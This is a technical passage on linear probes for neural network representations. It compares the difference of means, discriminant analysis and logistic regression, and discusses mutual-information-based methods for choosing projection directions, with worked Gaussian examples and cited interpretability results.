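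Two inputs with the same w·x have the same probability of being a "yes", even if they differ in other ways. Therefore I(w·x; y) = I(x; y), which means the projection loses no information about y. This holds for two classes, but more classes usually need more directions. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing predictive directions one after another, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and states that in this model the first is the discriminant direction.

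### From separation to bits

Along any direction v, the separation of the classes in standard deviations is

d(v) = v·δ / √(vᵀΣv).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d(v) is at most Δ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance between the means. d(v) equals Δ only when v is parallel to Σ⁻¹δ.

After rescaling, the projections of the two classes are normal with variance 1 and means −d/2 and +d/2. The log-odds in favour of the correct class, L, are then normal with mean d²/2 and variance d². For a balanced label, the information in the projection is

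I(d) = 1 − E[log₂(1 + e^(−L))].

The information has no closed form but is easy to compute numerically. A separation d of one standard deviation between the means gives 0.16 bits, two give 0.49, three give 0.76 and four give 0.91. For small separations the information is about 0.18d², so doubling a small separation roughly quadruples the information. The best cut-off is halfway between the means and classifies correctly with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

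In this model, more separation always means more information. Adding independent Gaussian noise to a projection with separation 2.5 and rescaling gives one with separation 2, and by the data processing inequality, this cannot add information. The direction with the lowest error therefore also carries the most information, unlike in the earlier example, where a 9% error rate came with less information than a 10% one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the projected classes, d²/2 in nats, gives the same ranking of directions. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) proves that discriminant analysis also maximises the pairwise divergences for several Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

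### A two-coordinate example

Take a representation with only two activations, x₁ and x₂, and a balanced label. The class means differ by δ = (2, 0). Within each class both activations have variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.6. The inverse of Σ is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.64) × [1, −0.6; −0.6, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying by δ gives w = (3.125, −1.875), which points the same way as (1, −0.6). The gap between the class means along (1, −0.6) is 2. The variance along it is 1 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the standard deviation is 0.8 and the separation is 2/0.8 = 2.5. The formula for Δ agrees, since √(4/0.64) = 2.5.

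| Direction | Gap between means | Standard deviation | Separation | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.6), discriminant | 2 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 89% | 0.64 bits |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 87% | 0.56 bits |
| (1, 0), difference of means | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 84% | 0.49 bits |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 0 bits |

The second activation, x₂, has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the label. It still adds 0.15 bits once x₁ is known, because it predicts part of the noise in x₁. When x₂ is one unit above its average, x₁ is on average 0.6 units above its class mean. Subtracting 0.6x₂ from x₁ removes this predictable noise, which reduces the variance within each class from 1 to 0.64 and leaves the gap between the class means unchanged.

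The combination x₁ − 0.6x₂ carries all the label information in the representation. Within each class, it is uncorrelated with x₂, and because the two are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. Together they determine the whole representation, but x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so it adds no information about the label.

An accuracy of 89% implies only that the projection carries between 0.51 and 0.79 bits, by the argument used earlier for 90%. Under the Gaussian model, it carries 0.64 bits.

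### Why the best classifier tilts

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the best direction for classifying differs from the line between the class averages. Suppose a language model represents the truth of a statement along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, and that this feature varies independently of truth. The line from the average false statement to the average true one is then the truth direction, but projecting onto it also picks up part of the unrelated feature, which blurs the two classes. A direction tilted away from the unrelated feature separates them better, even though it picks up a little less of the truth signal.

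The size of the tilt follows from the formula for w. Let f be a unit vector along the unrelated feature, let s² be the variance that the feature contributes along f, and let σ² be the variance of background noise in every direction. Then Σ = σ²I + s²ffᵀ, and inverting this matrix gives

w ∝ δ − [s² / (σ² + s²)] (f·δ) f.

The classifier's direction is thus the difference of means, δ, minus a share s²/(σ² + s²) of its component along f. If f is perpendicular to δ, that component is zero and the classifier points along δ. If the background noise is negligible, the whole component is subtracted and the classifier is perpendicular to f.

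The two-coordinate example has this structure. Its covariance is the sum of background noise of variance 0.4 and a feature of variance 1.2 along (1, 1)/√2, so the share removed is 1.2/1.6, or 75%. The component of (2, 0) along the feature is (1, 1), and removing 75% of it leaves (1.25, −0.75), again parallel to (1, −0.6). Removing all of it would give (1, −1). This direction eliminates the unrelated feature's effect but has more background noise relative to the class difference, so it separates the classes by only 2.24 standard deviations.

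Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses δ a mass-mean probe. When they tested a probe on data like its training data, they used the corrected version, Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ computed after subtracting each class's mean. This corrected probe is linear discriminant analysis. They also explain the correction geometrically. Multiplying every representation by Σ^(−1/2) makes the clouds round, and the best direction between round clouds of equal size is the line joining their centres.

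A direction that separates two classes well need not be the direction along which their means differ. This matters when someone uses a probe's direction to change the network. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added the probes' directions to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false translations of Spanish words. On their measure, a score of 1 means the model calls false statements true with the same confidence as it calls true statements true. The difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. Multiplying the discriminant direction w by the covariance matrix Σ gives the difference of means δ.

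### When the three common methods agree

The difference of means and the discriminant direction coincide exactly when Σδ is parallel to δ. The simplest case is a round cloud, where the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise the difference of means loses some separation, and the worst possible loss depends on how stretched the cloud is. If a is the largest variance in any direction and b the smallest, the difference of means keeps at least a fraction

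2√(ab) / (a + b)

of the separation Δ, by a result known as the Kantorovich inequality. In the two-coordinate example a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, so the bound is 0.8, and the example hits it exactly: 2 is 80% of 2.5. With a variance ratio of 10,000 to 1 the guaranteed fraction falls to 2%, which is close to no guarantee at all.

Logistic regression has no closed-form formula for its weights, but with unlimited data from the shared-covariance model it finds the discriminant direction. The true log-odds are linear in x, so the probe can match them exactly, and cross-entropy is lowest when it does. Marks and Tegmark give a proof in an appendix, but their theorem as stated restricts the weight vector to length 1. The result generally fails under that restriction and holds for the ordinary unrestricted fit.

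In practice most fits include a penalty on the size of the weights, and this pulls logistic regression towards the difference of means. For balanced Gaussian classes and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

w ∝ (Σ + (λ/b) I)⁻¹ δ,

where b is now the average of p(1 − p) over the inputs and p is the probe's probability of "yes". With no penalty this is the discriminant direction. With a very strong one, the identity matrix swamps Σ and only δ is left. The formula also shows that the same penalty has more effect when the classes are far apart, because a confident probe has a small b.

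This may explain a pattern in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Logistic regression and the difference of means gave almost the same direction for compassion in two language models (average cosine similarity of 0.99 and 0.98) and for honesty in one of them (0.94). The similarity was only 0.80 for honesty in the other model, where the classes overlapped more. The paper attributes this to the boundary rotating to improve accuracy when classes overlap. In the shared-covariance model, overlap alone cannot rotate the boundary, since halving δ leaves the direction of Σ⁻¹δ unchanged, but overlap combined with a penalty can.

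When there are more activations than training examples, logistic regression can give yet another direction, because its weights approach the direction with the widest margin between the training classes as the penalty shrinks to zero. Discriminant analysis fails in this case because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. For a layer with 4,096 activations, that matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances to estimate, while the difference of means requires estimating only 4,096 numbers.

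In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied the family (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which runs from the discriminant direction at small λ to the difference of means at large λ. They tested it on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six cases, the direction classified new examples best when λ was near the average variance per dimension, with an AUC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. If the projections were Gaussian with equal variances, these scores would correspond to class separations of about 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations, against 0.4 to 1.7. The projection would then carry 0.63–0.74 bits about a balanced label, against 0.02–0.40, so the covariance correction adds far more information here than in the two-coordinate example.

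The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they carry the same information. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle an instruction hierarchy, compared all three methods. Each method's direction separated the classes cleanly, even though the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.02 between the difference of means and the discriminant direction, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the discriminant direction and logistic regression. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average 0.01.

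That is possible because the separation along a direction depends on correlations between projections, and not on angles:

d(v) = Δ × correlation of v·x with w·x within a class.

If the cloud is long and thin, projections on two nearly perpendicular directions can be strongly correlated, because both mostly reflect position along its length. In the two-coordinate example, the projections on (1, 0) and (1, −0.6) have a correlation of 0.8, which again gives a separation of 2.

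The same caution applies to tests of whether a direction is reproducible. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated each direction from separate halves of the data and measured the cosine similarity between the two estimates. For English text and last-token vectors, the similarity was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression in one model, and 0.88 and 0.68 in another. In Yoruba, neither method reproduced its direction well (0.11 and −0.02 in the first model). The difference of means gives the steadier estimate of a direction, but two logistic probes with a cosine similarity of 0.52 could still make nearly the same predictions.

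### When discriminant analysis maximises information

Discriminant analysis maximises a ratio of variances, so it is guaranteed to maximise mutual information only under further assumptions. Petridis and Perantonis (2004), in *On the relation between discriminant analysis and mutual information*, set out conditions on the class distributions under which the two criteria give the same projection. For two classes and one direction, they agree if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances.

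The connection is visible if we write mutual information as the entropy of the projection minus its average entropy within a class. For balanced Gaussian classes with equal variance,

I(v·x; y) = ½ log₂(1 + d²/4) − N.

The first term is the information the direction would carry if the two classes together also formed a Gaussian, and it depends only on Fisher's ratio. N is how much lower the mixture's entropy is than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. In the two-coordinate example, the discriminant direction carries 0.68 − 0.04 = 0.64 bits and the difference of means carries 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49 bits. N grows more slowly with the separation than the first term does, so Fisher's ratio and the information rank directions in the same order. The first term alone doesn't measure information, because it exceeds 1 bit, the most a yes/no label can carry, when the separation is more than about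 3.5 standard deviations.

Without the Gaussian assumption, N can change the ranking. Zhang, Guan and Li (2011), in *A linear discriminant analysis method based on mutual information maximization*, cite earlier theoretical work showing that maximising information is optimal under broader conditions than discriminant analysis. Their method estimates the density of the projected points by smoothing, then adjusts the projection to raise the estimated information. In a toy problem, one class formed a compact cloud and the other a half-circle around it. Three existing methods produced directions almost parallel to the axes, while theirs produced two that followed the arc between the classes. On four standard datasets, it had the highest average accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and number of directions. No formula gives the best projection, and the search for it can stop at a poor solution.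 They started the search from the best of 50 random projections.

### Unequal covariances

If the two classes have different covariances, Σ₀ and Σ₁, the quadratic terms in the log-odds no longer cancel. The log-odds then contain

½ xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x,

and a single number w·x is in general not enough to compute them. The discriminant direction can even miss the most informative direction entirely. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent, that the class means differ by 1 in x₁ with a variance of 1 in both classes, and that x₂ has mean zero in both classes but a standard deviation of 1 for "no" and 10 for "yes". Discriminant analysis selects x₁, which carries 0.16 bits. The other activation carries 0.63 bits, since a value far from zero almost certainly means "yes".

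A linear readout cannot use those 0.63 bits. Marks and Tegmark quote a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which states that if all classes have the same mean, the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, or any other convex loss, ignores the input. The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. The text classifier described earlier hid mentions of a country from linear probes in much the same way. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy therefore needs a difference between the means, and a difference in spread can help only a nonlinear readout.

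The discriminant direction may also no longer be the best one for a linear cut. Discriminant analysis averages the two covariance matrices in proportion to the class frequencies, but the cut with the fewest errors may need a different weighting. That weighting depends on where the cut falls, which depends on the direction. There is no general closed-form solution, so *Bayes-optimal linear discriminant analysis under heteroscedasticity* derives an iterative procedure that minimises the error directly. The direction that minimises errors may also differ from the one that maximises information, because the separation d no longer determines both.

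## The best set of several directions

One direction is enough for two Gaussian classes of the same shape, but other labels need more. The best set of k directions is the one whose k projected numbers together carry the most information about the label. Requiring the directions to be at right angles does not lower the maximum, because the information depends only on the subspace they span. Several methods search for the whole set at once. The best of them usually beats discriminant analysis when there are far fewer directions than classes, but none is guaranteed to find the best set.

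### The joint problem

For a given number of directions k, the joint problem is to maximise

I(Ax; y)

over all matrices A with k rows and D columns. Let I_k be the maximum. It cannot fall as k grows, since a readout can ignore an extra number, and it reaches I(x; y) at k = D at the latest.

Let M be any invertible k × k matrix. Ax and MAx can each be computed from the other, so applying the data processing inequality in both directions gives I(MAx; y) = I(Ax; y). If two sets of k linearly independent directions span the same subspace, some invertible M turns one set into the other, so both carry the same information. Every subspace has an orthonormal basis, so a search over orthonormal bases alone still reaches I_k, as does a search over covariance-orthogonal directions alone.

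The information each direction carries on its own does depend on the basis. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, any two independent directions span the whole plane and together carry 0.64 bits. Separately, (1, 0) and (0, 1) carry 0.49 and 0 bits, for a sum of only 0.49. The discriminant direction (1, −0.6) and the direction at right angles to it, (0.6, 1), carry 0.64 and 0.12 bits, which sum to 0.76. The directions (1, −0.6) and (0, 1) are covariance-orthogonal and carry 0.64 and 0 bits, so their sum equals the 0.64 bits they carry together.

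### How many directions are enough

The sufficient linear dimension of a label is the smallest k for which I_k = I(x; y). A projection loses I(x; y | Ax) bits, so it loses nothing exactly when any two inputs with the same Ax have the same class probabilities. If the class densities are smooth and nowhere zero, the log-odds between each pair of classes have a gradient at every x. A projection that loses nothing must include all of these gradients in its subspace, so the sufficient linear dimension is the dimension of their span.

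If C Gaussian classes have means μ_1, …, μ_C and share a covariance matrix Σ, the log-odds of class c against class C have the same gradient everywhere, Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_C). There are C − 1 such vectors, so C − 1 directions are always enough to keep all the label information. Fewer are enough if the differences μ_c − μ_C are linearly dependent. For example, three classes with distinct means need only one direction if the means lie on a line, and two otherwise.

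The number can be much larger if two classes have the same mean μ and different covariances. The gradient of the log-odds is then

(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)(x − μ),

and the sufficient linear dimension is the rank of Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹, which can be as high as D. Take 1,000 independent Gaussian activations with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for "no" and 1.1 for "yes". All directions are equally good, and a single one carries about 0.003 bits about a balanced label. A hundred orthogonal directions carry about 0.27 bits, and all 1,000 carry more than 0.9. No smaller set of directions keeps everything, although one nonlinear number, the length of x, does.

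A label can also need two directions that are useless separately. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal activations, and let the label be "yes" when their product is positive. Each activation alone carries zero bits, and the two together carry the full bit. The diagonal directions do better than the axes. With

s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

the product x₁x₂ equals (s² − t²)/2, so the label is "yes" whenever |s| is larger than |t|. Given s, the probability of "yes" is the chance that |t| falls below |s|. Since |s| and |t| have the same distribution, this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average remaining entropy is 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits. Projecting on the diagonal thus gives 0.28 bits, the most that any single direction can give here, and the other diagonal adds 0.72. The second direction contributes more than the first, so a low I_1 is no evidence that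 I_2 is low.

### How many directions a linear probe reads

A linear probe for K classes uses at most K − 1 directions, whatever the shape of the classes. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) states this in terms of projections: projecting x orthogonally onto the span of the differences between the classes' weight vectors leaves every prediction unchanged.

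Hoang and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 11 positions in a long prompt held the requested key–value pair, or which of seven documents held the answer to a question. These probes depend on at most ten and six directions, respectively, of a representation with at least 1,024 dimensions. Hoang and colleagues use this to explain why probe accuracy did not follow effective rank, a measure of how many directions the token vectors within one input spread over. By the last layer, effective rank had fallen to 12% of its peak in a language model with attention layers and to 10% in a related model without them, but probes on that layer located the pair with 91% accuracy in the first model and 55% in the second.

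This limit applies to the readout, and the sufficient linear dimension may be higher or lower. A label that depends on the sign of x₁x₂ requires two directions, but a linear probe reads only one and gets nothing from it. For sixteen classes along a line, a probe may use up to fifteen directions, although one is enough.

Researchers who study labels with many values often build a subspace from the class means. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did this for quantities in two-digit arithmetic, such as the last digit of the answer, in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the representations for each value of the label, subtracted the overall mean, and gave more weight to values with more examples. A singular value decomposition then produced orthonormal directions, ordered by how much the class means vary along them.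 They kept the directions whose variation exceeded the 99th percentile from 1,000 random shufflings of the labels. The median number of directions kept was nine, the most that ten possible digits could give.

The method generalises the difference of means and, like it, ignores the covariance Σ within each class. It finds the span of the differences μ_c − μ_C, but the best subspace under the shared-covariance model is the span of Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_C). If the classes are far from spherical, the method's subspace can lose much of the label information even with the right number of dimensions.

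### Max-sliced mutual information

Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, study a closely related quantity for two random vectors, x and u. Their max-sliced mutual information is the maximum of

I(Ax; Bu)

over all A and B with k orthonormal rows each. The definition projects both vectors, but a label is a single categorical variable and needs no projection. The two problems are nearly the same anyway. Suppose the label is written as a vector of C entries with a 1 in the place of the correct class. Almost any projection of these C vectors, even onto one direction, keeps them distinct and loses nothing about the label. Maximising over B then changes nothing, and the result is I_k. However, the theorems below assume that both vectors have smooth densities, so they do not carry over to labels automatically.

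Max-sliced mutual information never decreases as k grows and never exceeds the full mutual information. Even at k = 1, it is zero only if the two vectors are independent. Likewise, if no single direction carries any information about the label, the whole representation carries none. This follows from a classical theorem that the distributions of all one-dimensional projections of a vector determine the vector's distribution. In the example with x₁x₂, neither axis carries any information about the label, so some other direction must.

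If x and u are jointly Gaussian, the maximum has a closed form in bits:

−½ Σ log₂(1 − ρ_i²), summed over i from 1 to k.

The ρ_i are the canonical correlations. ρ₁ is the highest correlation between any direction of x and any direction of u, ρ₂ is the highest among directions uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. With canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best single direction carries 1.20 bits, the best two carry 1.52 and the best three 1.59. The best set of two contains the best single direction, so choosing directions one at a time would lose no information here. The canonical directions are covariance-orthogonal but usually not at right angles in space. To prove the formula, Tsur and colleagues first show that exchanging one constraint for the other doesn't change the maximum.

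They estimate the maximum for other distributions by training a network that takes Ax and Bu as inputs and learns to give higher scores to true pairs than to shuffled ones. The two projections form the network's first layer, so training adjusts them together with the rest. For a network with ℓ hidden units and n samples, the expected error is at most

c √k (1/√ℓ + k/√n).

To keep the sampling part of this bound constant, n must grow with the cube of k, so four directions need at least 64 times as many samples as one. The constant c also depends on k and on the size of the region the data occupy. The bound assumes that training finds the network's best possible setting, which nobody can guarantee.

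An ordinary probe can do the same for a label. Its first layer computes k weighted sums of the activations, a nonlinear network turns these k numbers into class probabilities, and both are trained together on the cross-entropy loss. H(y) minus the loss on fresh data is a lower bound on I(Ax; y) for the projection A that training found, and so also on I_k. Hewitt and Liang's ten-direction probe had this form, but with a linear readout.

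Maximising information instead of correlation makes a practical difference. Tsur and colleagues split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, and looked for the k directions in each half that share the most information with the other half. They trained a classifier to recognise the digit from the top half's projections onto its k directions. With one direction, its accuracy was 27%, against 26% for canonical correlation analysis. With eight, it was 67% against 55%, and with twenty, 79% against 70%. The search did not use the digit labels, so these figures do not show how close the directions come to the best ones for the label.

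### Averages over random projections

Averaging over random projections avoids searching for the best ones. *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) draws A and B at random from all matrices with k orthonormal rows, estimates the information between the two projections, and averages over repeated draws. The average is zero only if the vectors are independent, and it is never higher than the max-sliced value. The number of samples needed to estimate the full mutual information can grow exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, while the average requires only estimates in k dimensions.

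The average can be misleading about how much information there is. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows that it increases with redundancy, meaning the same information repeated across many coordinates. In the paper's main example, each of the d coordinates of x has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of u and is independent of everything else. The total information is then d times that of one pair, but the average for single random directions goes to zero as d grows. Even as ρ approaches 1 and the total becomes infinite, the average stays below about 3/(d − 1) nats.

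With ten coordinates and a correlation of 0.9, the total information is 12 bits, but the average over random directions is only 0.07 bits. If every coordinate of x is replaced with a copy of its first coordinate, and the same is done to u, the total falls to 1.2 bits. The average rises to 1.2 bits, because every random direction now captures the same pair of coordinates.

Semenenko and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulated noisy channel. They prepared a highly correlated five-dimensional signal in two ways before adding noise. The channel carried 7.5 nats when they removed the correlations between the coordinates, but only 3.0 nats when they just equalised the variances. The average over single random directions was lower for the decorrelated signal, at 0.17 nats compared with 1.82 for the other.

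Averaging the information over random directions is no better suited to labels. Suppose two round classes in 4,096 dimensions have means three standard deviations apart. The best direction carries 0.76 bits about the label, but the average over random directions is about 0.0004 bits, because the means are only about 0.05 standard deviations apart along a typical random direction. If all 4,096 activations were instead copies of a single number, almost every direction would carry as much as the best one.

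Semenenko and colleagues point out that the max-sliced version also misses dependence that is spread over more than k components. Ten pairs of coordinates with a correlation of 0.5 share 2.1 bits in total, more than the 1.2 bits shared by one pair with a correlation of 0.9. With k = 1, however, the maximum is 0.2 bits for the ten pairs and 1.2 bits for the single pair. This is a fault in a substitute for the full mutual information, but it is correct for a probe, which is meant to measure what k directions can carry.

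### Why discriminant analysis is not enough

For any number of classes C, discriminant analysis picks the k directions along which the class means vary most relative to the variation within classes. In the shared-covariance Gaussian model, C − 1 such directions keep all the information about the label. With fewer, the selected directions can be a poor choice even when the method's assumptions hold exactly.

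For example, suppose four equally common round classes have a standard deviation of 1 and means at (0, −6), (0, 0), (0, 6) and (20, 0). The means vary most along (1, 0), so discriminant analysis picks that direction first. This direction separates the distant class perfectly but leaves the other three overlapping completely, which gives 0.81 bits. Along (0.6, 0.8), the means land at −4.8, 0, 4.8 and 12, and the projection carries about 1.97 of the possible 2 bits. Discriminant analysis prefers the first direction because its criterion keeps growing as one class moves further away, even when that class is already clearly separate and the extra distance adds almost no mutual information.

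The methods below try to maximise the information itself, or something closer to it.

### Torkkola's pairwise forces

An optimiser needs an objective that it can compute from samples and differentiate with respect to A. Torkkola, in *Learning Discriminative Feature Transforms to Low Dimensions in Low Dimensions*, gets one by replacing Shannon's entropy with Rényi's quadratic entropy, −log ∫ p(z)² dz. The corresponding measure of dependence between the projected numbers z = Ax and the label is

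Σ_c ∫ (p(z, c) − p(z) p(c))² dz,

which is zero when z and the label are independent.

The method estimates each density by placing a Gaussian on every projected training example. The integral of a product of two Gaussians is a Gaussian function of the distance between their centres, so the objective becomes a sum over pairs of examples and needs no numerical integration. The objective's derivative with respect to one projected example acts like a force on that example. Examples of the same class attract each other, examples of different classes repel each other, and a further attraction acts between all examples regardless of class. The method uses the chain rule to convert these forces into a change in A, then projects the data again and repeats.

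Computation time grows with the square of the number of examples, so Torkkola replaces the individual examples with a few Gaussian components per class. The time then depends on the number of components. The procedure first projects the data with an initial guess for A and fits the components in the projected space, which avoids fitting them in the full space. It then computes the mean and covariance, in the original space, of the examples assigned to each component. Matrix products then give the projected components for any new A, so the optimiser no longer needs the individual examples.

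Across 30 combinations of dataset and number of directions, covering five datasets, the pairwise version averaged 77.8% accuracy and the faster version 77.0%. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance and ignores the labels, averaged 69.6%. The gains were uneven. On satellite images, both versions reached 65% with one direction, compared with 42.5% for discriminant analysis, but with four directions all three methods were within about two points of one another. On letter recognition with three directions, the pairwise version reached 62.8%, discriminant analysis 53.1%, and the faster version 48.3%.

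The measure above changes with the scale of the projection. When the projection is a single number, halving it doubles the integral but leaves the Shannon information unchanged. The two measures therefore cannot have the same extrema in general, although Torkkola cites earlier work for the view that the two kinds of entropy do. A search with this objective has to fix the scale of A, so the constraint on A can now affect which projection is chosen.

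### Nenadic's Gaussian approximation

Information discriminant analysis, which Zoran Nenadic published in 2007, keeps Shannon's definition but simplifies one term. If each class is Gaussian, the entropy of the projection within a class has a simple formula, and only the entropy of the mixture of all classes has none. Nenadic replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same covariance. The objective in bits becomes

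½ log₂ det(AΩAᵀ) − ½ Σ p(c) log₂ det(AΩ_cAᵀ),

where Ω is the covariance of all the data and Ω_c that of class c. Gradient ascent then looks for the best A. Replacing the separate covariances Ω_c with their average turns this into the objective of discriminant analysis.

Keeping the covariances separate lets the method use differences in spread. In the earlier example, discriminant analysis missed the activation that differs only in spread. Nenadic's method correctly picks that activation, but its objective gives a score of 1.17 when the true information is only 0.63 bits. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with its covariance, so the objective always overestimates the information if the classes are Gaussian. The error grows as the mixture separates into clumps. In the example with four classes, the covariances are equal, so the method picks the same poor direction as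 discriminant analysis.

### Following the gradient of the information

Chen, Carson and colleagues (2012), in *Communications Inspired Linear Discriminant Analysis*, maximise the Shannon information without replacing it. They add a little Gaussian noise to the projection, so that z = Ax + noise, and use a theorem from communications engineering about how information changes with A. Let R be the inverse of the noise covariance. The gradient of I(z; y) is then

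R A S, where S = Σ p(c) E[(x̂_c − x̂)(x̂_c − x̂)ᵀ | c].

Here x̂ is the average x given z, and x̂_c is the average x given both z and the class c. The matrix S therefore measures how much also knowing the class would change the best reconstruction of the representation. If knowing the class would not change it, S and the gradient are both zero.

The proof uses the fact that the information z carries about the label equals its information about x minus its information about x within a class, I(z; y) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | y). By the earlier theorem, the gradient of each term on the right is RA times the covariance of the error in reconstructing x, and S is the difference between these two covariances.

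The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians, to each class, and choose a starting A.
2. Draw random values of z from the fitted model (2,000 in the experiments) and use them to estimate S.
3. Move A a small step along the gradient, then replace it with a nearby matrix whose rows are orthonormal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until A stops changing.

The orthonormality constraint stops the optimiser from raising the information just by scaling A up, a purpose it does not have in the original problem. Because the amount of noise is fixed, longer directions make the noise smaller relative to the signal. If the noise is equal in all directions, every orthonormal basis of a subspace still gives the same value.

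Chen and colleagues compared the methods on satellite images (six classes), letters (26) and handwritten digits (ten). Their version of the Rényi method subtracts the average class entropy from the total entropy, which removes the dependence on scale. The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly using one Gaussian per class.

| Data | Directions | Discriminant analysis | Nenadic | Rényi | Shannon gradient |
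|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 73.2 |
| Satellite | 5 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| Letters | 4 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 60.4 |
| Letters | 8 | 75.2 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 79.4 |
| Digits | 1 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 51.6 |
| Digits | 3 | 67.6 | 53.6 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Digits | 9 | 89.4 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

The advantage over discriminant analysis is largest with few directions. On the digits, it is 16 points with three directions and 2 points with nine. On the satellite data, it disappears at five directions, one fewer than the number of classes, which would be enough in the shared-covariance model. Nenadic's method does badly on the digits, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to its use of a single Gaussian to represent ten very different classes.

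Chen and colleagues justify maximising information by noting that the lowest possible error rate is at most half the label's remaining entropy in bits. More information lowers this bound but does not necessarily lower the error rate, as the earlier example with error rates of 9% and 10% showed.

Accuracy also depended on how well the class model fit the data. With ten Gaussians per class instead of one, the Shannon method's accuracy on the letters rose from 66% to 83% at five directions. Discriminant analysis also improved, from 63% to 76%, although its directions did not change, so a better readout accounted for much of the gain.

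### Why the joint search is hard

The information is not a concave function of A, so a hill-climbing optimiser can stop at a poor solution. In the example with four classes, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) each carry about 1.97 bits. The direction halfway between them, (0, 1), carries only about 1.5 bits because two of the classes coincide there. Chen and colleagues note that the corresponding problem of reconstructing a signal becomes concave after a change of variables, but the problem of recovering labels does not.

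The objective can also be almost flat where the search begins. Suppose a label depends on the sign of x₁x₂, and the other 4,094 activations are independent noise. The best direction carries 0.28 bits, but a random one carries less than a ten-millionth of a bit on average. With any realistic amount of data, sampling error would hide the slope towards the best direction. Restarting from many random projections would not help much, since nearly all of them are equally uninformative.

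The objective also becomes harder to estimate with each added direction. A histogram with ten bins per direction has ten cells for one direction and 10,000 for four, so most cells are soon empty as directions are added. The methods above avoid this by assuming, for example, that the densities are smooth or are mixtures of a few Gaussians. If the assumption is wrong, the optimiser maximises the wrong quantity. The optimiser also tends to select subspaces for which the training data happen to give too high an estimate of the information.

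A probe's loss on fresh data gives a lower bound on I_k, apart from sampling error, even if the search for directions was poor. The only upper bounds are the entropy of the label and the information in the full representation, which is hard to estimate. If adding an eleventh direction brings no improvement, the first ten may be sufficient, or the search may have failed to find a better set of eleven.

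Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space takes k(D − k) numbers, so a joint search for ten directions in a layer with 4,096 activations has to set 40,860 numbers. Choosing the directions one at a time replaces this with ten smaller searches, each setting at most 4,095.

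## Choosing directions one at a time and at right angles

Greedy orthogonal selection replaces one large search with k small ones. It finds the direction that best predicts the label, then repeatedly adds the best direction at right angles to all those already chosen. Each search is easy because it scores each candidate on its own. But the information a candidate adds depends on the directions already chosen, and requiring right angles accounts for this poorly. A second direction at right angles to the first may only repeat the first one's information about the label. A direction that carries no information on its own may also add some when combined with the first.

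### Why the procedure is popular

Step i of the procedure is to minimise

E[loss(v·x, y)] over v, subject to v·v_j = 0 for every j < i,

where v_1, …, v_(i−1) are the directions from the earlier steps. With a yes/no label and a linear readout, the loss is the cross-entropy of logistic regression. It is convex in v and the constraints are linear, so no step has poor local minima. (This depends on the readout. If the score is the mutual information itself, even the search for one direction can have several peaks, as in the earlier example with four classes.) An equivalent recipe is to subtract from every representation its component along the first direction, fit an ordinary probe to what remains, and repeat.

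Choosing directions one at a time also orders them by training loss. Each step searches a subset of the directions available at the previous step, so the lowest training loss it can reach is the same or higher. The first four directions of a 16-direction projection are also the 4-direction projection, so an experimenter can fit a long list once and keep only the first k. An experimenter using a joint search has to repeat it for each k, because the best pair need not include the best single direction.

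Without a constraint, every step of the search would solve the same convex problem and return the same direction. The simplest rule that prevents this is to make each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Unlike the alternative described below, this rule does not require an estimate of the covariance matrix.

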